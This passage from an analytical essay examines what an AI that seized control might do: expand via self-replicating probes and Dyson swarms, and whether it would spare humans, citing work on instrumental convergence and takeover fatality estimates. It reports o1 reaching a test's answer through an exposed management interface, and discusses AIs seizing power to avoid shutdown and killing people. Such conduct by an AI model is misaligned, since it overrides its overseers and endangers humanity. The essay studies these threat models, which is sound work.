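Launch capacity has grown a great deal since the NASA study. SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets more than 160 times in 2025. At about 17 tons each, those flights could carry some 2,800 tons a year to low Earth orbit. A dedicated Falcon 9 flight costs around $70 million, or about $4,000 a kilogram. Metzger and his colleagues reported that SpaceX expected $1,500 to $2,400 a kilogram with its larger Falcon Heavy.

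Three Falcon 9 flights could lift the mass the 12-ton plan needs in low orbit, and about 24 could lift enough for NASA's 100-ton seed. Landing the machinery would be harder. The commercial lander Blue Ghost, which reached the Moon in March 2025, carried about 100 kilograms of instruments.

The closest thing to industry in space is a set of plans for orbital data centres. In November 2025 the company Starcloud launched a small satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. That month Google also announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for clusters of satellites with AI chips, and aimed to launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

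Sunlight in space is free, but cooling a data centre there would take a lot of hardware, because a vacuum carries no heat away. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter had expected both the energy and the cooling to be free. Radiators at 60 °C shed about 1.4 kilowatts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of them, along with about three square kilometres of solar panels.

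Launch costs are still too high for orbital data centers to make commercial sense. Binder's $425,000 AI server costs about $42,500 per kilowatt if it draws ten kilowatts. If a satellite weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, launching it at $4,000 a kilogram would add $80,000 per kilowatt. Google thinks launch prices might fall to $200 a kilogram by the mid-2030s, which would cut the added cost to $4,000 per kilowatt. At that price, the extra power from constant sunlight might be worth the cost of launch, but repairs would remain difficult and the chips would still go out of date within a few years.

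A million one-ton satellites would weigh a million tons, several hundred times what Falcon rockets could lift in 2025, but a millionth of a trillion tons. More importantly, they would all be made on Earth. Astronauts have printed tools in orbit since 2014, using plastic brought from the ground, but nobody has yet made a working machine in space from lunar or asteroid material. Orbital data centres could lead to the cheaper rockets and better radiators that a seed factory would need, but they would do much less to advance the mining, refining and chipmaking it would need to copy itself.

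## Probes to other stars and galaxies

Once a Dyson swarm surrounded the Sun, an AI that wanted more energy would have to get it from other stars. The Parker Solar Probe, the fastest spacecraft so far, would need more than 6,000 years at its top speed to reach the nearest one.

Shipping a whole industry between stars would take enormous energy, so most proposals send one small probe that can build the rest. A launcher near the home star accelerates the probe, which coasts for most of the journey with nearly everything switched off. It slows down near its target, lands on an asteroid or small planet, and starts making solar panels, mines and factories from the local rock. The factories then build a new launcher and copies of the probe, which leave for other targets.

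Armstrong and Sandberg, who proposed dismantling Mercury to power such launches, distinguish the replicator, which copies itself, from the probe, which also includes the rocket that slows it down. They consider replicators weighing between 30 grams and 500 tons. The upper figure comes from a 1980 design by Robert Freitas that would take 500 years to copy itself, mainly because it collects fuel slowly. The lower figure is based on living things such as acorns, the smallest of which weigh about a gram and can grow into oaks that make more acorns.

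A 30-gram probe could store enough data, since a gram of DNA can hold almost 10^21 bits. But the 30-gram figure is still speculative. An acorn is a limited precedent for such a probe, because it needs soil, air and water, and an oak does not make computers or rocket engines.

In older schemes, probes hop from star to star. Armstrong and Sandberg would instead send probes from a single starting point directly to every reachable galaxy, because a longer flight takes more time but hardly any more energy. The probes that reached a galaxy would build a swarm there and launch copies to all its stars. Two or three generations of replicators could then reach nearly every star.

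### The energy to reach every galaxy

At speeds close to that of light, *c*, a probe of mass *m* and speed *v* has a kinetic energy of

*E* = (γ − 1)*mc*², where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

One of Armstrong and Sandberg's probes weighs 15 tons, travels at 80 per cent of light speed and brakes with a fusion rocket. At that speed *v*²/*c*² is 0.64, so γ is 1/0.6, or 1.67. The probe's kinetic energy, (γ − 1)*mc*², is 0.67 × 15,000 × 9 × 10^16, or about 9 × 10^20 joules. Launching one probe would take as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half, even if the launcher wasted none.

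At that speed, probes could reach 762 million galaxies. Sending two to each, in case dust destroys one, takes 1.37 × 10^30 joules, the energy the Sun emits in an hour. The swarm turns a third of the sunlight into usable power, and Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half of this power reaches the probes. The swarm would therefore have to collect all the Sun's light for six hours.

| Braking method | Launch speed | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
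| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission rocket | 50% of light speed | 35 tons | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

A probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of space to slow it down, which works only for very distant galaxies.

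These times cover only collecting the energy, not launching the probes. Launching 1.5 billion fusion probes in six hours would mean about 70,000 launches a second. The times also depend on the replicator weighing only 30 grams. With a 500-ton replicator, the fusion probes would need the swarm's entire output for 11,400 years, which is still short compared with the flights.

### The limit set by expanding space

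The space between groups of galaxies is expanding, so a probe has to chase targets that are moving away from it. The philosopher Toby Ord works out how far anything leaving now could get. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, uses the standard cosmological model, in which distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. That is a continuous growth rate *H* of 0.058 per billion years. If space already expanded at exactly this rate, light leaving now would after a time *t* have covered, measured in today's distances,

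(*c*/*H*)(1 − e^(−*Ht*))

Light sent out today can reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light years. There are about 20 billion of these, less than 5 per cent of the galaxies in the observable universe. The limit would be *c*/*H*, or 17.3 billion light years, if space were already expanding at its eventual rate, *H*, but it is currently expanding somewhat faster.

The limit of how far probes could travel shrinks by about a light year each year, which puts about three galaxies, or one in five billion of those now reachable, permanently out of reach. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20 per cent. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach.

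The expansion of the universe also slows any probe that coasts. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes can get no further than 7.6 billion light years. According to Ord, a craft that maintained 80 per cent of light speed would get 80 per cent as far as light, or 13.2 billion light years. It could keep up its speed by stopping at galaxies along the way and launching again. This would put about five times as many galaxies within reach as the direct flights that Armstrong and Sandberg prefer, but every stop would add another landing and another round of copying.

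All these distances are based on the assumption that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If it weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, there might be no limit on how far probes could reach. The DESI galaxy survey has reported hints that dark energy is weakening, but they are not yet conclusive.

### Dust, braking and very long flights

Although the physics of launching a probe at close to light speed is well understood, the engineering is not. Particle accelerators push protons to almost the speed of light, but nobody has accelerated a visible object to even a thousandth of it. To reach 80 per cent of light speed at 100,000 times the Earth's gravity, a probe would need a magnetic track 60 million kilometres long, about the distance from the Sun to Mercury. Lasers or particle beams could push a probe without a track.

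During the flight, the main danger is dust. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive a blow of 800 kilojoules, about the energy of an exploding grenade. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain of dust weighing one and a half billionths of a gram hits that hard. If a probe with cross-section *A* travels a distance *d* through space containing ρ dangerous grains per unit of volume, the number of probes needed for one to arrive is

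*R* = e^(*dA*ρ)

For the most distant galaxies, they calculate that *R* is about 31 and round it up to 40. With ten times as much dust, *R* would be 31^10, or nearly 10^15. They name dust as one of their two most vulnerable assumptions, along with rocket efficiency. The real dust density could also be lower, because their estimate starts from an upper limit.

The formula is just as sensitive to the probe's cross-section, assumed to be one square centimetre. A 15-ton probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long if it were as dense as water. A more practical cylinder, ten metres long, would take nearly 5,000 impacts, each about as powerful as a grenade, on the longest flights at 80 per cent of light speed. A thick shield might absorb them, and the probe could drop the shield before braking, but launching the extra mass would take more energy.

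Braking is the least convincing step. There is no station at the destination to catch the probe, so it has to carry its own fuel. At these speeds, the rocket equation becomes

starting mass / final mass = e^((*c*/*u*) artanh(*v*/*c*))

where *u* is the exhaust speed. For a fusion rocket with exhaust at 8.4 per cent of light speed, the ratio is about 456,000, which is why a 30-gram replicator needs a probe of roughly 14 tons. If the exhaust were half as fast, the ratio would be squared and the probe would weigh six million tons.

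Armstrong and Sandberg also assume that the engine gradually uses its own structure as propellant. By the time the probe had slowed to 29 per cent of light speed, it would weigh one kilogram, including its fusion reactor. Nobody has yet run a fusion power plant of any size. A magnetic sail, which would slow the probe by pushing against a galaxy's magnetic field, could remove the need for most of the fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg leave it out as too exotic, and nobody has flown one.

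Some fuels would also decay on the way. "Eternity in Six Hours" bases its fusion rocket's efficiency on deuterium and tritium, but half of any tritium decays in about 12 years. Deuterium and helium-3 are stable and release about as much energy per kilogram, but are harder to fuse. The fission rocket runs on uranium-235, which has a half-life of 700 million years. On a flight of a billion light years at half the speed of light, more than four fifths of it would decay before the probe arrived.

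The rest of the probe would have to last as long. The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, have worked for about half a century, whereas a flight to the Andromeda galaxy at 80 per cent of light speed would take about three million years. Cold would slow chemical decay, but radiation would still damage the probe. Ord suggests tougher materials, self-repair and spare probes. Spares would help against accidents, but a flaw in their shared design could disable them all. An AI could first send a few probes to Andromeda and wait for them to report back. This would take less than six million years, during which about 0.1 per cent of the reachable galaxies would move out of reach.

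Copying errors are probably easier to deal with. The biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015 that they would build up over many generations until the probes stopped working. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) replies that probes that keep their instructions intact would avoid this, and that expansion continues as long as probes copy themselves faster than they fail. Engineers already know how to protect digital data. If each bit in a file has a one-in-a-million chance of changing, taking the majority of three copies cuts that chance to about three in a trillion. Errors would also have little time to build up over only two or three generations. Worn tools that make slightly worse tools could be more of a problem, as could an AI that deliberately rewrote its own instructions.

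Expansion to other stars in our galaxy has much better support than expansion to other galaxies because it requires far less optimistic assumptions. A fusion rocket with the same exhaust velocity would need a starting mass of about 1,600 tons to stop a 500-ton replicator travelling at a tenth of light speed. Launching it would take slightly less energy than launching one of the 15-ton intergalactic probes. At that speed, crossing the galaxy's 100,000 light years would take a million years, which is short compared with the galaxy's age.

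### Why nobody has arrived

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that humans are alone in the galaxy. He reasoned that any civilisation slightly more advanced than ours could build self-replicating probes, which would reach every star within a few hundred million years. Probes from an older civilisation should therefore have reached us already, but none are here. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) extends the argument to an expanding universe, using a deliberately simple model that leaves out differences in behaviour and changes in the probes.

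Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a sensible civilisation would never build self-replicating probes, because it could not be sure of stopping them. Starting from one 500-ton replicator, the machines would need fewer than 120 doublings to equal the mass of all the stars in the galaxy.

Their warning explains why some civilisations might refrain, but it explains the silence only if all of them do, or if the cautious ones stop the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg object that every group within every civilisation would have to make the same choice, without any contact between most of them. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) makes a similar objection to the idea that technology has a universal ceiling, which it calls contrived. A builder could also limit the number of copies, so machines could expand without consuming everything.

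Travel between galaxies makes the absence of alien probes more puzzling. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes leaving two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.57 million galaxies. If one galaxy in 860,000 had sent probes by then, we would expect probes from three of them, and the chance of none arriving would be 5 per cent. Their absence therefore seems to show that civilisations that send probes between galaxies are rarer than that, although if probes had arrived long ago and used up the Earth, humans would not exist to observe them.

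### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model based on this selection effect. It calls a civilisation "grabby" if it expands steadily, visibly changes the space it occupies, prevents others like it from arising there, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it.

They start from how early humans seem to have appeared. If life has to pass through *n* very unlikely steps to produce a technological civilisation, its chance of doing so within a time *T* is proportional to *T*^*n*. With six steps, doubling the time raises the chance 64-fold. Most stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, so most civilisations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and his co-authors suggest that grabby civilisations impose a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no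 new civilisation can arise in empty space, so any civilisation that sees an empty sky must have appeared early.

The model has three parameters:

- The power *n* measures how steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time. From the timing of events in the Earth's history, they put it between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle estimate.
- A constant sets how often these civilisations appear. They estimate it by treating humanity's date as typical of the dates at which grabby civilisations begin.
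- The expansion speed has to be high, probably over half the speed of light, because we see no large alien regions in the sky.

The third estimate relies on the time light takes to reach us. A civilisation that expands towards us at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance by the time we can first see it. Faster expansion leaves less warning, so most observers who have not yet been overtaken see nothing.

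Under these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. If our descendants also expanded, they would meet one after roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. An AI expanding from Earth would therefore get at most about 4 per cent of the 762 million galaxies within range of its fusion probes, because other civilisations would take the rest.

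*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether human evolution needed such unlikely steps. It does not claim to disprove them, but without them the model gives much less reason to think humans appeared early. Hanson and colleagues themselves find that humans' early appearance is less puzzling if *n* is low and planets around long-lived stars cannot support advanced life.

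Treating our date as typical is also a weak basis for an estimate, since it is one data point from a species that may never expand. The model uses the empty sky to set the expansion speed, so the empty sky cannot also serve as evidence for the model. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* argues that the model conflicts with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales, but adds that searches of distant galaxies could test the model. The evidence for grabby civilisations is so indirect that the estimated meeting time is best read as a consequence of these assumptions.

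### What the silence says about AI

AI that destroys the civilisations that build it could explain why we see no signs of aliens, as some people propose, only if the AI then stays in its home system or hides. If it built swarms around other stars, it would be as visible as its makers would have been. The grabby aliens model applies equally to expanding AIs and expanding civilisations.

The silence is therefore evidence against the combined claim that civilisations are common, AI often takes over from them, and the AI usually expands where others can see it, but it does not show which part is false. Suppose someone thinks an AI in control is as likely to expand visibly as not. They also think civilisations are equally likely to be common enough for us to expect five visible expansions by now, if AIs do expand visibly, or so rare that we should expect none. If civilisations were common and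 their AIs expanded visibly, the chance of an empty sky would be e^−5, or less than 1 per cent. An empty sky therefore nearly rules out that combination and leaves the other three about equally likely. The probability that AIs expand visibly falls from a half to about a third, as does the probability that civilisations are common. The selection effect makes this modest evidence weaker still.

An AI might also expand without being noticed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine industry could spread too slowly and faintly for us to see, so the lack of visible signs is evidence only against conspicuous expansion. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that one swarm in a distant galaxy would probably escape notice, yet could power probes to every star there. Ord describes how even a large civilisation could hide by delaying visible activity in each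 galaxy until the light from it would reach outsiders no sooner than its probes.

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible would struggle to hide, because it would surround most stars with collectors that turn starlight into infrared heat. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none that turned more than 85 per cent of its starlight into such heat. This makes it unlikely that AIs of this kind have already filled many nearby galaxies, but a few small machines in our solar system could easily have escaped notice. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner have suggested looking for alien artefacts in photographs of the Moon.

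## Whether an AI in control would expand, and what it would leave to humans

An AI could have the means to fill the galaxy and still stay at home. Whether it used them would depend on its goals.

The usual argument that an AI would expand is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy, matter and computing power. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and guard their goals against change unless their builders explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Omohundro also expected such systems to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

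Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not share human goals. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help achieve nearly any final goal. If both are right, one can predict that an AI will seek resources without knowing its final goal. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* went further and argued that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligent AI.

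### What philosophers dispute

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis on an imagined agent with randomly chosen desires. He concludes that the agent is no more likely than not to choose to acquire resources, or even to promote its own survival. When the agent makes a single choice with known results, having more resources is just one of those results, and random desires are as likely to rank it low as high.

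A reader of Gallow's draft objected that the thesis is about getting into a better position for later choices, which a single choice leaves out. Gallow does find that random desires favour choices that keep more options open, and a simple case shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that taking resources leaves *m* final outcomes within reach and refusing them leaves *k* others. If each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that its favourite requires the resources is

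*m*/(*m* + *k*)

With 99 outcomes against one, the chance is 99 per cent. But the result depends on how one counts outcomes, and there is no agreed way to count them. For example, if every arrangement of an untouched Earth counted separately, *k* would be enormous. Training also does not produce goals at random, so either calculation is weak evidence about a particular AI.

In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the thesis that they will. But he doubts that it predicts much, because one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would include an AI that had just taken over.

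A takeover would also be some evidence of ambition, since an AI that wanted little would have less reason to take control. If modest and ambitious AIs were equally common, but the ambitious ones took over ten times as often, ten out of eleven AIs in control would be ambitious. The evidence would be weaker if modest AIs often seized power just to stop people from switching them off.

### Goals that need few resources

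Some goals would limit an AI's growth. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Other goals could require few resources, such as keeping one building supplied with electricity.

Yudkowsky doubts that an AI with modest goals would stay modest. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he argues that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build a successor that was not lazy. He also expects training to leave an AI with many goals. If more energy always helped with even one of them, the AI would have a reason to enclose the Sun in a Dyson shell.

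Yudkowsky's example of persistence is o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a hacking test, the program o1 was supposed to attack failed to start because the test was faulty. The model found a management interface that the testers had left open, started a new copy of the program and made it reveal the answer. Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI on harder problems makes it try harder. That seems right, but persistence within a task is very different from wanting all the Sun's energy.

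A reader of the essay's LessWrong version, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, offered a counterexample. HexHex is a program that learned the board game Hex by maximising its chance of winning. Once it is sure to win, it takes more moves than it needs to finish. Its developers tried penalising long games, which either changed nothing or made it play worse. But an AI in control of the world would rarely be as certain of success, so it might keep gathering resources to raise its chance of meeting a modest goal from 99.99 to 99.999 per cent.

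Yudkowsky also argues that easygoing AIs would not satisfy the companies that build them. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call that a failure and build another. This argument holds only while companies are free to try again, and a modest AI that had already taken control could stop them.

### Caution, impatience and inward-looking goals

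An AI might get less and less value from each extra unit of energy. For example, if it valued a power supply of *R* terawatts at *R*/(*R* + 18), today's world energy use would give it half the maximum possible value. Covering all the Earth's land with solar panels would give it 99.7 per cent, and capturing the Sun's whole output would add only the remaining 0.3 percentage points. Such an AI would not accept a 1 per cent risk of losing everything to build a Dyson swarm, but it would still build one if there were no risk.

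Caution could also be a reason to expand. An AI confined to one planet could lose everything to a single accident, and colonies around other stars would protect it. But each colony could become a rival if its goals drifted.

An impatient AI would place almost no value on distant resources. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in a century is worth about 1/22,000 as much as the same benefit now. A probe travelling at a tenth of light speed would take a century to reach a star ten light years away. Factories on Earth that could double in a year or two would still be well worth building, so an impatient AI might industrialise the Earth quickly and never send a probe.

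Finally, an AI might care only about its own internal state, such as a number in its memory that records its reward. It would need little energy to keep that number high, but it might want defences around the computer that stores it. How much it expanded would depend on how secure it judged itself to be.

These exceptions show that expansion is not inevitable, but they are weaker evidence that it is unlikely. Several AIs might hold power, and expansion requires only that one of them tries to expand and the others do not stop it.

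### The cost of waiting

Even an AI that wanted every reachable galaxy would have little reason to hurry if it had no rivals. Each year of delay puts about one reachable galaxy in five billion permanently out of range. Starlight also goes uncollected in the meantime. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so a year's delay wastes roughly a ten-billionth of what it could supply. Together these losses come to about 3 × 10^-10 of the eventual total per year of delay.

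If a delay of *t* years raises the chance of success by *p*, it is therefore worthwhile as long as

*p* > 3 × 10^-10 × *t*

An AI could justify waiting about 33 million years for one extra percentage point of safety. If it spent a thousand years testing probes, it would lose less than a millionth of what it could otherwise gain.

Nick Bostrom made the same comparison for humanity in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that every second of delay in colonising our local supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10^29 human lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because the delay would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that could follow.

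The argument from useful means therefore supports expansion much more strongly than it supports haste. But delay would still lose the AI a little, so it would have no reason to wait unless it gained something by waiting. It would probably take its time over steps where mistakes were dangerous, such as releasing self-copying machines, and otherwise go as fast as it could.

Impatience changes this result. At a discount rate of only 1 per cent a year, a month's delay reduces the value of expansion by about one part in 1,200, more than 30 million times the loss for a perfectly patient AI. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, points out that most kinds of impatience also make a takeover less likely. An impatient AI gains less from a victory that takes years and is more willing to accept a deal with people.

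### Races between AIs

Even the most patient AI would lose resources to rivals if it delayed expanding. Suppose two equally large AI economies are competing for unclaimed land or asteroids, and one pauses for a month. If both double every year, the one that pauses ends up with about 48.6 per cent of the combined total instead of half. If both double every month, it ends up with a third. A sole ruler would lose about one part in 40 billion from the same pause.

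Binder's claim that competition makes restraint unstable is therefore plausible for AIs as well as for states. However, if two rivals pause together, neither loses its share. Each would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and AIs that could inspect each other's code or factories might find this easier than governments do. Restraint would also be safer if territory were easier to defend than to seize, because a slow grower could keep what it had.

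Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what a very long race between the stars would do. He assumed that colonists have varied goals, that each colony decides for itself, and that nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed systems, so the first to arrive keeps them. A colony gathers resources for a while and then launches *N* seeds, or small colony ships, towards new systems. If *A* seeds must leave for one to survive the journey, the number of colonies multiplies in each generation by

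*G* = *N*/*A*

Suppose that *G*, the average number of a colony's seeds that survive to found another colony, is above 1 at the front of the expansion. Some colonists could then leave a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and pull ahead without dying out. Their descendants would take over the front, and others could pull ahead of them in the same way, until *G* had fallen to 1.

Colonists at the front would therefore put nearly everything they gathered into ships that never arrived. Sturdier ships would be extremely valuable. If the danger per light year is constant, *A* grows exponentially with distance, so halving the danger reduces the number of ships needed to its square root. By Hanson's figures, a trillion ordinary seeds are worth as much as a million that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough.

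Hanson compares a race among colonists to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists in a hurry would skip projects that took too long to yield a return, possibly including collecting most of a star's light. A race might therefore produce fewer Dyson swarms than a single patient AI would. In two cases he analyses, colonists also do best to stay in their home system until growth there slows. An industry that still doubled every year would therefore have good reason to stay near the Sun.

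*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that this selection needs many generations. With hops of ten light years, crossing ten billion light years takes a billion generations. The direct flights in *Eternity in Six Hours* take two or three generations, which gives selection little opportunity to act. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson himself says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. A single AI that gave every probe the same protected goals would have coordinated them in advance.

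Competition also doesn't have to determine what the winners eventually do with their resources. A probe could be instructed to expand as fast as possible and pursue its real goal only once it could reach no more unclaimed resources. If the extra instructions slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall 0.01 light years behind over a distance of ten billion light years.

### How little sunlight the Earth needs

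The Earth catches the sunlight that would otherwise pass through a disc of its own radius, *R*. At the Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, that light has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*², so the Earth's share is

π*R*²/4π*d*² = (*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10^-10

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. People often conclude from this that an AI that could use the rest of the solar system would leave Earth alone.

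Yudkowsky answers with an analogy to Bernard Arnault, a businessman with about $170 billion. The same share of his fortune is $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. If he did send it, the reason would be that he wanted to, not that he was rich. Yudkowsky claims only that the size of the solar system does not protect people from an AI that does not care about them. An AI that did care would not need a large solar system to spare them, since human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is less than a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

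A gap in a real swarm would let through more than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, because the Sun is much wider than the Earth. For people to see the whole Sun, a gap in a swarm at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across, and it would let through roughly one part in 73,000 of the Sun's light. Most of that light would miss the Earth, though collectors further out could catch it.

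The gap alone would also not save the Earth. A reader of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth* noted that the Earth would receive ordinary sunlight plus about as much energy again in infrared from the swarm. Doubling the heat raises the absolute temperature by 19 per cent, which would take the average surface temperature from 15 °C to about 69 °C before any climate feedbacks. The AI would have to shield the planet from the infrared or send it in another direction. This would still take little of the AI's resources, but people would need active protection, which an AI that merely ignored them would not provide.

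### Whether trade would protect people

People might hope to pay for their sunlight through trade. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the faster country needs 26 hours and the slower one 50. If the faster country makes extra buns and swaps them for hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours.

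This calculation assumes that both countries keep their land and workers. It does not show that the slower country's products are worth more than its land would be to the faster country. When tractors replaced horses, the work a horse could still do was often worth less than its hay. If an AI could use a field or a watt of sunlight better than people could, it would gain more by taking it than by trading for what they made with it.

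One reader replied that small countries with hardly any army still trade with powerful ones, because war usually leaves the powerful country worse off than compromise would. The reader also thought AIs might get rich within existing law. This is a serious argument against expecting a takeover, but it is much weaker after one, because people could no longer impose serious losses on AIs that took their property. Another reader pointed out that once AIs produced everything, they would only have to agree among themselves to stop paying people.

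### How much concern would be enough

Slight concern for humans is a more promising reason for an AI to spare them. In his post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares observes that horses are still around because some people like having them. He agrees that an AI would spare people too if it cared enough about them, but says nobody knows how to build such an AI.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount about humans to spare them. He estimated that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving nature and respecting gods they do not believe in. Because training seems likely to produce messy preferences, he thought nobody could be confident that an AI would care less than that about the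 species that made it. He still put the chance of billions of deaths after a takeover at around 50 per cent.

Soares accepted that an AI might well care slightly about something resembling humans. But he expected it to build its own improved version of them, much as people protecting wild animals might also redesign the animals' lives to remove suffering. Another participant asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind would not also be one-trillionth cruel. Both objections seem sound. Christiano's argument makes complete indifference less likely, but it does not show that people would welcome the AI's slight interest in them.

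An AI might also spare people out of caution. It could suspect that it was in a simulation built to test how it treated its creators, or that it would one day meet aliens who judged it by its record. If sparing the Earth meant giving up a billionth of its resources, a two-in-a-billion chance of losing everything as punishment for killing people would be reason enough not to kill them. But probabilities that small are impossible to estimate with confidence, and whoever ran the simulation might reward something else.

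Greenblatt bases rough estimates on these considerations and presents the numbers as speculative and low-effort. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow the AI's industry by less than a month. He puts the chance that an AI in control has at least a slight motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent, and the chance that a slight motive is not enough at about 20 per cent. Together, these give a roughly 70 per cent chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough.

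| Cause of death | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| The takeover itself | No figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |
| Deliberate hostility | 8% | 4% |
| All causes | No figure, but about 50% of people die on average | 25% |

The figures for the takeover assume that industrial expansion does not cause extinction. Greenblatt also counts scanning someone's brain without consent as a death if the person would object on reflection, so the stored scans in *AI 2027* would not count as survivors.

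The 70 per cent result depends mostly on the estimated 85 per cent chance that an AI would have at least slight concern for humans. One reader who followed the same reasoning put this chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, and attributed most of that to possible trade with aliens. At 12 per cent, the result falls to about 10 per cent, and industrial expansion would probably kill nearly everyone. Nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement, because it concerns the preferences of a kind of system that does not exist.

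### Why the first years are the most dangerous

Sparing people would take up the largest share of an AI's resources while its industry was still confined to the Earth. If it put solar panels on the rest of the land, leaving all cropland free would reduce its possible solar power by about 11 per cent. Once it had a full Dyson swarm, all the sunlight reaching the Earth would be less than a two-billionth of its supply. If it eventually used the stars of every reachable galaxy, the share would be around 10^-31. The drop from 11 per cent to less than a two-billionth, a factor of more than 200 million, would take 36 doublings. At one doubling a year, people would have to survive for 36 years before sparing them took up so small a share.

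Heat and pollution would make this period worse. Christiano considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a much more important and plausible cause of death than a Dyson swarm. People could starve in a climate where the AI's machines could still operate, even if the AI did not want anyone's land.

A patient AI without rivals could easily avoid this if it cared at all. If it made food with electricity at 10 per cent efficiency, feeding eight billion people would take about 8 terawatts. Solar panels covering 200,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Great Britain, could supply that. But the AI would have to build the food factories before the farms failed, and keep people cool as the planet warmed.

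If AIs were racing each other, the same concern might not be enough. An AI might judge that leaving cropland free would put it behind a rival, and that falling even slightly behind would put its survival at risk. Both AIs could end up destroying a habitat that each would have preferred to keep.

Human resistance would also matter most in this period. An AI with only a small lead over people could have reason to kill many of them to secure its position, which is why Greenblatt expects more deaths from takeovers by weaker AIs. But an AI that still needed human workers or allies would have reason to spare people. So the most dangerous point might come just after the AI's factories could run without people, while people could still damage them.

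Surviving this stage would not make people safe from an indifferent AI. Earth has 18 times Mercury's mass, and an AI that had used up the smaller planets might want its material.

### Indifference, mild concern and hostility

| Attitude to people | One patient AI | An impatient AI, or several in a race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifference | People die when industry takes their land or ruins the climate, unless the AI hardly expands | The same, probably sooner |
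| Mild concern | Many people probably survive, perhaps in shelters on a ruined Earth | Concern may be too weak to justify any delay |
| Strong concern | People survive, and probably most of nature too | Most people probably survive, at a real cost to the AI |
| Hostility | The AI kills people or mistreats them, whether or not it expands | The same, unless the race takes up all its resources |

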